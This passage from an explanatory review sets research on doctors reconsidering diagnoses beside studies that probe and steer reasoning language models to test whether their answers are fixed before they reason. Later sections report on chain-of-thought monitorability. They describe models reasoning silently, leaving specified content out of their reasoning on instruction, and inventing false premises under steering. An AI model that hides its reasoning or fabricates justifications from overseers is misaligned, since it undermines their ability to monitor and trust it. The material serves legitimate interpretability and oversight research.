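In another study in the thesis, junior doctors reasoned aloud through psychiatric cases and could choose to use a reflection table. Most used it and liked it, much as O'Sullivan and Schofield's interviewees liked their checklist. The doctors changed their diagnoses in only a few cases, and accuracy improved in those cases with or without the table.

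### Going back to the case

*Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) tested parts of the structured reflection procedure separately. The study gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. For each case, the doctors wrote down a quick first diagnosis, saw the case again, and gave a final diagnosis. One group received no further instructions. The other groups had to write down findings that supported their first diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both, but no group had to name an alternative diagnosis.

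| Task before the final diagnosis | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Seconds on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List supporting findings | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List contradicting findings | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |
| All doctors | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 |

The overall gain was statistically clear, but it was only about a third of a case per doctor. It did not depend significantly on the task, and the doctors who listed supporting findings had the largest increase. Mamede and colleagues had thought contradicting evidence might help most, since people tend to look for findings that support what they already believe.

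The researchers' conclusion that simply returning to the case was enough may be too strong. Doctors without a task gained 0.02, while the other groups gained between 0.04 and 0.07, and groups of about 40 are too small to show whether that difference is real. The trial gives more reason to doubt that considering contradicting evidence has a special benefit than to believe that an unguided second look works as well as a guided one.

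Mamede and colleagues calculate a relative improvement of 22% here, compared with 40% or more in earlier experiments with similar doctors and complex cases. They point out that full structured reflection took five to seven minutes a case, whereas these doctors spent about two. These doctors also never had to examine the grounds for a rival diagnosis. The improvement may have been smaller because of the missing steps or because of the shorter time, but this comparison doesn't show which.

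Mamede and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results of reflection trials. In several experiments that found no benefit, doctors had to be careful from the start. In one of these, they summarised the case and listed alternatives before settling on a diagnosis, and did no better than doctors who trusted their first impression. In the experiments that found a benefit, doctors first committed to a diagnosis and then went back to check it. Mamede and colleagues think this second step works by drawing attention to findings the doctor had overlooked or misread. They cite an experiment in which doctors benefited from reconsidering only when they could look at the case again.

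Rereading a case is evidently not enough to improve a diagnosis, because someone can reread a finding several times and still not see what it means. The students in Lambe's study returned to the text after a first diagnosis and became no more accurate. Neither did the residents in the second-look trial, though their second look was very brief.

### When new facts arrive

*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) reports much larger gains. Nine kidney specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, and six residents in the same specialty diagnosed ten cases. They had to commit to a diagnosis after seeing only the main complaint and some background, such as the patient's age and the clinical setting. Then they received the rest of the case. For half the cases, the instructions were close to structured reflection.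 For the other half, the doctors had to draw a scheme for working out the cause of the complaint and use it to analyse the new data.

The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66%, and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Together they changed 35% of their diagnoses, and 96% of the changes were corrections. Among Lambe's students, 43% of the changes were corrections.

Bass and colleagues attribute the improvement to analysing the first diagnosis, but their doctors also had new facts. A first diagnosis based on a complaint and an age is often just the best available guess, so a doctor can abandon it without much attachment to overcome. No group received the extra data without instructions, so we cannot tell how much the analysis added. The exact procedure seems to have mattered less than the data. The specialists failed to produce a scheme in 70% of the cases that called for one, yet their accuracy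 did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions.

The experiment is small and covers one specialty, but it shows that experienced doctors can abandon an early diagnosis. They dropped most of their wrong first diagnoses once they saw evidence against them. If a diagnosis has to resist later reasons to count as a commitment, most of these were not commitments. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, even though the cases by then contained enough information to get them right. Bass and colleagues suspect that some doctors gave too much weight to data that supported their first idea. Others may not have known what the data implied.

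### What the doctor doesn't know

Several researchers, including some who developed structured reflection, argue that missing knowledge is a major source of diagnostic error and that the field has been too quick to blame biased thinking. If mental shortcuts cause most errors, doctors should make more errors when they hurry and fewer once they are taught to recognise biases. If missing knowledge is the main cause, a little hurry should hardly matter, doctors who know more should make fewer errors, and the remedy is to learn more about the relevant diseases.

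A fair amount of evidence suggests that diagnostic errors come more from gaps in knowledge than from hasty or biased reasoning. Instructions to work quickly or carefully have generally made no difference to accuracy, although severe time pressure did make novices worse. Accuracy rises with licensing exam scores and with experience of similar cases. Courses on bias, such as the seminar that Sherbino and colleagues tested, have done little to reduce errors. Biases are also hard to identify. Experts who reviewed accounts of other doctors' reasoning barely agreed on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, even though the reasoning was the same.

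Whether reflection helps may also depend on how much a person knows. In one experiment, it helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Presumably the residents could solve the simple cases without reflecting, while the students knew too little to solve the complex ones even when they reflected. Reflection would then help people who know enough to solve a case but have not yet used that knowledge.

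This could explain the results from Lambe's students, although they had usually heard of the disease, since about 70% of their lists included the right diagnosis. Many of them may not have known which findings distinguish it from the alternatives. A student without that knowledge can fill in the whole table and still have no good reason to prefer one row to another. Changing a diagnosis would then be about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, which is roughly what happened.

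Missing knowledge can't explain every error, though. The second-year residents in Rotterdam made errors because they had recently seen similar cases, and reflection improved their answers without teaching them any new medicine. So at least some of them already had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it at first. Many errors probably involve both causes, and existing studies don't show how much each contributes.

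In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this kind of error by improving knowledge beforehand. They randomly assigned 91 internal medicine residents in Brazil to practise on diseases associated with either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents compared and contrasted the possible diagnoses to learn what distinguishes similar diseases. Later they saw a case of one disease and then a similar-looking case of another. Residents without the relevant practice were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the earlier diagnosis, and their accuracy was 40% lower.

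Croskerry had hoped to protect doctors from bias by teaching them about their own thinking, but these residents gained their protection by studying diseases. The editorial *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available* points out that the first diagnosis to come to mind is often right, and quick to reach. Doctors who know more about the diseases can keep relying on it while making fewer mistakes. The protection is probably narrow, since practice with jaundice is unlikely to help with chest pain. The residents also reflected on the cases as they learned, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of knowledge from that of reflection.

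Attempts to teach the reflection procedure itself have had less success. Kuhn and colleagues report that an earlier study had doctors study experts' reflections on sample cases, and that this did not work. Checklists show a similar contrast. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes content checklists, which cover the problem itself, from process checklists, which cover how to think and include questions such as "what else can it be?" A content checklist for reading electrocardiograms reduced errors in several studies, though the benefits of such lists are often small or limited to some clinicians. SLOW, a process checklist, did not improve accuracy.

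### What to expect from a prompt

If reasoning models respond as doctors do, telling them to doubt their answer should be the least useful part of a prompt to consider alternatives. Asking "What else could it be?" should produce a longer list of possible answers, which is more likely to include the right one, but should have little effect on the model's final answer. Asking the model to re-examine particular findings should help more. In the invented case, that could mean asking which findings pneumonia doesn't explain, and this should help only a model that has learned what wide pupils can indicate. A new fact, such as a positive test for cocaine, should help most.

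The comparison with doctors is weakest on the value of rereading. Rereading a case helps doctors partly because they may have skimmed past a finding or forgotten it. A model can draw on every word of the case at each step of its reasoning, so it may gain less from rereading, unless its early decision affects how much weight it gives those words.

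## Can a model's answer be read before it starts to reason?

Some of a model's decisions can be read before it starts to reason. In 2026 several groups trained probes that predicted a model's tool call, or its answer to a yes-or-no question, from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes such studies as a "rapidly forming cluster". The probes are much less accurate on harder questions, probably because the model works out its answer as it writes. Researchers also steer the models and remove or falsify their reasoning to test whether the early answer controls the final one.

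### How researchers build a probe

To train a probe, researchers record a model's activations at one chosen token on many questions and label each recording with what the model finally did. A model has dozens of layers, each producing its own list of numbers for that token, so researchers train a separate probe for each layer they sample. They usually report the best one, which slightly overstates the result.

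A logistic probe turns its weighted sum z into a probability with the function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2.44 gives 0.92, the invented model's early probability for pneumonia. Training adjusts the weights w to reduce the average of

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where ŷ is the probe's probability and y is 1 if the model called the tool and 0 if it didn't. This penalty grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong.

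A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. With μ for the average activation before each answer, its direction and its score for a new question are

w = μ_yes − μ_no

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

The score s ranges from −1 to 1. A logistic probe has thousands of freely adjustable weights, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A simple subtraction is less able to fit such patterns.

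Researchers test both kinds of probe on questions left out of training. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 therefore ranks cases well, but it can still put a fair number of them on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

Steering adds the same kind of difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations as the model runs. With α = 1, the change equals the average gap between the two kinds of case. Researchers often use values of 10 or more, and a change that large could disrupt the model whatever its direction. A steering experiment therefore needs a comparison with an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

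### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small reasoning models with public weights. Each request came with a set of tools, such as a weather lookup, and the model had to decide whether to call one. Most requests came from When2Call, a test in which a tool call is the right response about 57% of the time. In the other cases, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. A second test, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), included both simple requests that a tool could handle and requests that didn't match the available tools.

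Before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped markedly about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the model introduces uncertainty at the start of its reasoning in order to check its decision.

The early prediction matched the late one, made at the end of the reasoning, more than 80% of the time, and the late prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly. Two unrelated predictions that were each "call" 57% of the time would agree in about 51% of cases. When the early and late predictions differed, in up to a fifth of cases, either the early prediction was wrong about the model or the reasoning changed the decision. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

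Some of the early accuracy may also come from easy requests. When2Call includes requests with no tools, and anyone who saw the empty list could predict that the model would not call one. Such cases would raise the AUC whether or not the model had decided anything.

The researchers then tried to reverse the decisions by steering. For each combination of model and test, they took 100 requests on which the model had called a tool and pushed it away from calling, and another 100 on which it had not and pushed it towards a call. With reasoning switched on and the strongest push, these shares of the decisions flipped:

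| Model and test | From call to no call | From no call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract says that steering flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, but some of the weakest steering flipped fewer, including only 3% of GLM-Z1-9B's decisions on When2Call when it was steered towards a call. As a check, the researchers also steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no decisions. The tool-call direction therefore influences the models' decisions, although in five of the eight settings about half or more of them stayed the same even under the strongest steering.

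Steering worked better when the model reasoned. On When2Call, the strongest steering flipped 18% and 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning off, compared with 49% and 62% with it on. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so several hundred tokens of reasoning meant several hundred more rounds of steering. The larger effect is therefore not clear evidence that the early decision controls the reasoning. The experiment shows that steering along this direction affects decisions, but not how much of the effect came from the state before reasoning began.

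### Reasons for a decision the model didn't make

The request "play baby Shark" came with only one tool, which set the playback volume. The probe's predicted probability of a tool call was 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song and offered to adjust the volume. With steering, it reasoned that the request was about music, not volume, and that the user might want the song, and then set the volume to 100.

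To find out how common this was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with the original and choose one of six descriptions. The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of pairs, compared with about 17% expected from random choices. On When2Call, they agreed about 58 responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that the model had supported the call with facts, default values or user intentions that were not in the request.

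Steering Qwen3-4B away from a tool call on the same test produced less invention and more hesitation. Of the 27 such flips on which the judges agreed, 18 showed mainly extra hedging and repeated re-evaluation. A model needs some reason to treat an unsuitable tool as suitable before calling it, but a doubt is enough to justify doing nothing. A confident probe didn't always mean that the decision would resist steering. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe put the chance of a tool call at 0.9992, but the steered model reasoned about whether the city name needed a state after it, wrote nearly three times as much, and ended by asking for more details. The tool call survived steering when the request was for the weather in Quintana Roo, where the probe was equally confident.

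Reasoning often grew longer when the decision stayed the same. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call, average reasoning length rose from 208 to 477 tokens in cases where the decision stayed the same, and from 537 to 741 in cases where it flipped. When they pushed the same model towards a call, reasoning stayed almost exactly the same length in cases where the decision did not change.

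In those figures, the decisions that flipped were also ones the model had reasoned about for longer before it was steered. This held in all eight combinations of model, test and direction, though the difference was trivial in one. The most likely explanation is that the model reasons longer about closer calls, so steering mostly reversed decisions that were less settled to begin with. But longer reasoning also gives steering more tokens to act on.

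### Yes-or-no questions

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* concerns five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They are not reasoning models in the strict sense, because their developers trained them to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering. They reasoned in this study because the prompt included an instruction to do so and four worked examples.

The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement followed from premises about the order of three objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers randomised whether option A meant yes or no, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

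They also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
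|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1 point | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | none | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.91 | 9 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 10 points | 6% | 32% |

The early answer was easiest to read on the two tasks where reasoning barely helped. On logical deduction, individual models had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that they worked out much of the answer while writing. But how much reasoning helped only partly explains how predictable the answers were. Reasoning raised accuracy on the sports questions by nearly as much as on logic, yet the sports answers were far easier to predict. Of the five models, Gemma 2 9B improved most on logic with reasoning and also had the most predictable logic answers. A weaker model's answers may be partly arbitrary, and so hard for any probe to predict.

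Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so in those combinations the model could reach most of its answers without writing anything first. Differences between the two tests may explain why the figure for logic is low despite the 10-point gain in accuracy. The ellipsis test kept the worked reasoning in the examples, which the researchers think made it easier, and it included only questions the model had already answered correctly.

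Misleading reasoning had a much larger effect, though it varied by task. Probes predicted answers about anachronisms and social acceptability equally well, but a false rationale overturned 68% of the answers about anachronisms and only 18% of those about social acceptability. It changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms. The researchers describe these early answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons can overturn them. A probe's high AUC evidently gives little indication of how firmly a model holds an answer.

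The researchers also compared steering the models along the probe's direction with steering them along random directions of the same length at right angles to it. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every combination. Random directions flipped up to about half the answers in the smaller models, as one would expect if a large push made them guess. They flipped far fewer in the larger models.

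Some steered models produced a false premise that supported the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him shooting a free throw was plausible. Others reasoned correctly but gave answers that contradicted their reasoning. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

The researchers take invented premises as evidence that steering changed a model's decision without destroying its ability to reason, because the model has to choose a false premise that supports the conclusion. That interpretation fits the Messi case, but many other cases were less clear. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini classed 47 as coherent arguments from false premises and 40 as true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. It classed 108 as having both faults, which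 looks more like general damage to the model's reasoning.

Steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may partly have pushed the model towards writing "yes" or "no" at the last moment. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer begins. They don't claim to have edited a stored decision.

They are also cautious about what the probe detects. When they converted its direction into words, they sometimes found general concepts, such as "impossible" on the anachronism task, rather than a statement like "my answer is A". In the smallest Gemma model, many of the words were meaningless. A model may represent that something in a sentence is impossible without representing a decision about its answer, and an observer could still infer the answer from that.

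### A reasoning model that didn't respond

One result in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests that models with extensive training in reasoning might behave differently, which would make the findings above matter less. The researchers repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The early AUC for this model exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than the other models' on the remaining tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms.

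They suggest that a reasoning model mostly decides on its answer within its chain of thought. Its developers rewarded it for correct answers reached after reasoning, which gives the written tokens more influence on the final answer. If they are right, the model could lean towards an answer early on with little effect on the one it finally gives.

But steering is a doubtful test for this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the same model's tool-call decisions were highly predictable before reasoning, though the early predictions agreed with the late ones less often than in their two main models. They left it out of their steering experiments because it has a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens, and this requires a different steering technique. The weak result could mean that the early answer didn't matter, or that steering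 failed to change it. The strongest evidence of steering in reasoning models concerns one kind of decision, whether to call a tool.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared easy and hard four-option multiple-choice questions. The easy ones came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected test of knowledge in 57 subjects that mostly requires recall. The hard ones came from GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

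At each point in the reasoning, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways: they used a probe, they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer at once, and they showed the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini had to judge whether the writer had indicated an answer yet, without solving the question itself. If the probe and the forced answer correctly predict the final answer while Gemini still can't tell, the model has an answer that its written reasoning doesn't yet show.

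An ordinary linear probe failed at this, with an average accuracy of 32% where chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues wanted one probe that worked anywhere in a long text, but a single token's activations in mid-sentence often contain no information about the answer. They instead used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight most. Its accuracy was 88%. The same probe trained on randomly shuffled answers stayed at chance, so it wasn't solving the questions itself.

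The dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found early in the reasoning could also be due to their method, which trained a linear probe on one token at each position. The last token of a prompt might summarise the request well, while a token 5% of the way into the reasoning might mostly concern the sentence in progress. The decision could then remain in the model's earlier activations, but a probe that reads only the current token would miss it. Probes within the reasoning can also have the opposite problem, because they may detect a word that the model is about to write rather than its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines this possibility.

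On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed an answer. On the hard ones, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, with zero meaning the same rate. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on easy questions and 0.012 on hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

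Reasoning added almost nothing on some easy questions. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in an answer was at least 90% from start to finish. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, which would look like careful deliberation to anyone counting the alternatives, but the probe's confidence hardly moved.

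The result was different for a question about the output of a line of Python code. The probe's top prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through each option. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning mentioned that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe then switched to a different answer. A relevant detail reversed the model's clear early preference even after further reasoning had strengthened it. A doctor who reconsidered pneumonia on noticing the wide pupils would be doing much the same.

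Boppana and colleagues looked for such turning points more widely, asking Gemini to mark places where a model backtracked, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions, these occurred 0.020 times per step when the probe was confident throughout and 0.045 times otherwise. Spontaneous remarks such as "let me reconsider" therefore carry some information about internal uncertainty. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe in DeepSeek-R1's easy answers but to come before one in GPT-OSS 120B, and the pattern changed with the choice of time window.

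These remarks were unprompted. A model told to reconsider would probably produce the same phrases whether or not it was uncertain, so they would be less informative.

The probes also made it possible to stop the reasoning early with little loss of accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence, and taking the probe's answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy on the easy questions and saved 68% of the tokens. On the hard questions, an 80% threshold kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even when no answer is available at the start, one often settles well before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for that point directly by cutting the reasoning off after each step, sampling the answers the model would then give, and marking where they settle. Probes could locate this boundary from activations in several model families.

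Boppana and colleagues did not use steering, so their results show when an answer becomes available but not whether it causes the final answer. But the forced answers come from the model itself, so the probe is unlikely to have found a pattern the model couldn't use.

### From small open models to frontier ones

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models with about 4 and 9 billion weights, and the main experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used models with at most 9 billion. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B are far bigger, but both date from 2025, and current frontier models are much more capable. Outside researchers usually can't train probes on frontier models because the companies don't release the weights.

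The trend with size suggests that early answers become more common as models improve. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained to imitate it, using the same easy questions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1, the probe was accurate almost immediately. The three models in between, with 7 to 32 billion weights, differed little from one another. Large models may remember answers that small models have to work out.

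Tests of what frontier models can do without writing any reasoning support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, published its latest results in December 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model it had tested before could solve problems that would take about six minutes.

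*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a wider set of tasks. It estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time without a chain of thought. The horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour because the model came close to the top of the scale. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models' time horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

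A model that answers such a problem directly must do most of the work inside its layers before it starts writing the answer. So in principle, it could have an answer to many more questions before its reasoning starts. Times for maths problems don't translate directly into medicine, but residents in the second-look trial took under two minutes to diagnose a short written case, and a frontier model seems well able to make such a diagnosis without reasoning in text.

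These tests forbid written steps, so they measure whether a model can reach an answer immediately, not whether it does so when it is free to reason. A model with this ability might still leave its answer open while it works through the evidence, as the weak steering result in GPT-OSS 20B may suggest. People also give stronger models harder problems. If early answers depend on how hard a question is for the model answering it, a frontier model could have an early answer to an ordinary clinical case but none to a difficult research problem.

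Models' ability to reason without written steps seems likely to keep growing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how this ability develops at OpenAI and found that it is stronger in models whose initial training has given them lower perplexity, meaning they predict ordinary text more accurately. Developers already try to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the connection and urges all the leading companies to publish their figures.

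Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a new design that draganover describes as a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing the next word. Steering and probing methods developed on older designs may need changes to work on Astra, just as GPT-OSS 20B seems to need its own steering technique.

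Wang and colleagues also found that later training, including training on text from other models, can make it easier for a model to control what its chain of thought contains. They treat this control and silent reasoning as imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model. In the AISI tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A model that can leave material out on request can presumably also add it, including a list of alternatives that does not affect its answer.

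## Is an answer that can be read early already a commitment?

Even if a probe can predict a model's answer before the model starts to reason, the model may not have decided yet, because anything that will later affect the answer also carries information about it.

An answer can be predictable before the model commits to it. If a model always writes its most likely next token, the prompt completely determines the answer, so a probe of unlimited power could predict it by doing all the model's computation in advance. The probe would be right even if the model switched answers six times while reasoning. Researchers therefore use small probes, which can't do the model's reasoning but can still learn shortcuts.

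### Predicting a careful judge

A court reporter who has watched a judge for years may be able to predict most verdicts from the charge sheet, even if the judge hears every case with an open mind. This works because the facts on the charge sheet are often the ones that later persuade the judge. Similarly, a probe might predict pneumonia for the invented patient because it detects fever and chest discomfort, and the model usually ends with pneumonia when a patient has both, but the wide pupils could still change the model's answer.

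One check is to compare a probe of the model with a classifier that sees only the words of the question. *Why2Speak* makes this comparison. Qwen3-8B, running as a reasoning model, read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak up (to correct a wrong deadline, for example) or stay silent. A probe applied before the reasoning predicted the model's decision with an AUC of 0.664, while a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631. The gap is no larger than the uncertainty in either figure, so it is little evidence that the model decided early.

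The researchers also trained a version of the model to answer immediately, so its decision should already be present at the end of the prompt. The same method predicted that decision at that point with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone. The weak early reading in the reasoning version is therefore unlikely to be due to an insensitive probe.

The reasoning version apparently encoded what was wrong in a conversation before it was settled whether the model would mention it. The conversations had five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or a missing source. Before the reasoning, a probe identified the right kind about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for chance and 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had dropped to 34%.

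The result is limited even on this task, since the main tests used short, reconstructed scenes. In complete conversations, the activations held only a modest amount of information about the decision beyond what the words provided.

Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports a text-only comparison, so some of their high scores may come from obvious features of the questions. But even a probe that beats a word-counting classifier may have detected a general concept such as "impossible" rather than a decision. Admittedly, a question as simple as the one about the iPhone at Iwo Jima leaves little to decide once the model has detected the iPhone, but a diagnosis leaves much more because the findings may conflict.

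### The next name in the text

A probe may also detect the word the model is about to write. A model that weighs several answers has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates this signal from the final answer by training two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the final answer and the other to predict the candidate the model will name next.

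The main task used artificial puzzles in which every candidate appeared once, in the same role, so the wording did not give away the answer. The models wrote out their reasoning as ordinary text, with any built-in thinking mode switched off. The researchers kept the responses that reached the correct answer and took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one.

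| Model | Next candidate: probe accuracy | Next candidate: guessing | Final answer: probe accuracy | Final answer: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (353 puzzles) | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (308 puzzles) | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

The two guessing rates differ for a reason. With K candidates, a blind guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next candidate named is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). The researchers subtract each rate, averaged over the puzzles, before they compare the probes:

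Δ = [A_next − 1/(K − 1)] − [A_final − 1/K]

A_next and A_final are the two accuracies. For Qwen3.5-4B, Δ is about 0.70. The probe for the final answer was only 0.035 above guessing, too little to pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

This could mislead a study of consider-the-alternative prompts. Just before the model writes "cocaine" in the invented case, a probe might point strongly to cocaine, even if the model is naming it only to dismiss it. A researcher could then wrongly report that the prompt had changed the model's opinion. Prompts that ask for alternatives make a model name more of them, so they would produce more of these errors.

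The confound can also make a decision seem to arrive suddenly. In Qwen3.5-4B's responses, the probe's accuracy at reading the final answer rose from 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in the conclusion to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens afterwards, it had fallen to 0.389. This quick drop fits preparation for writing a word better than it fits a decision, which presumably would persist after the model wrote the answer.

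The probe might have been too weak to find the final answer earlier. To check, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations. The probe's accuracy was 0.221 with no added signal, 0.249 with a thirtieth of the full signal, 0.317 with a tenth and 0.975 with the full signal. The probe would therefore miss a natural signal of the same form only if it were very faint, but the model might represent its answer in some other form.

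More likely, the models had no answer yet. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on these puzzles when it had to answer immediately. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's output can reflect a mention rather than a preference, but it doesn't show what happens when a model does have an early answer.

This confound is a much bigger problem for probes within the reasoning than for probes before it. At the last token of the prompt, a reasoning model is usually about to write something like "The user", not the name of an answer. The early readings of tool calls mostly avoid the problem, although they might still reflect features of the request.

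### When the final answer is easier to read

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* also contains a counterexample to its main result. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its thinking mode on. The researchers applied attention probes at points in the reasoning where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat a fixed guess by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat it by 23.

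The probe could already predict the model's final answer before the model had mentioned any option, scoring 40 points above the fixed guess. It was picking up the model's answer, not solving the questions itself. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours the final answer because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next mention keeps changing. But the reversal is large, and the researchers can't say what caused it, because the model, task, probe and positions all differed from those in the puzzles. They tried to test two models on the same two tasks, but couldn't reliably train probes for the next mention on the puzzles. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B's final answers on MMLU were also easier to read than its next mentions, so the choice of model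 can't be the whole explanation. The kind of question seems the most likely cause, since a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question at once but has to work out the puzzles.

Neither result shows what controls the final answer, and the attempts to find out failed. The researchers first tried steering. To check the method, they steered the model at the point where it gave its answer. This should have changed some answers but changed none of the 400, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

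They then replaced the model's activations just before it named one candidate with its activations from just before it named another. The model named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement activations came from a random point in the same response. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when nothing was replaced.

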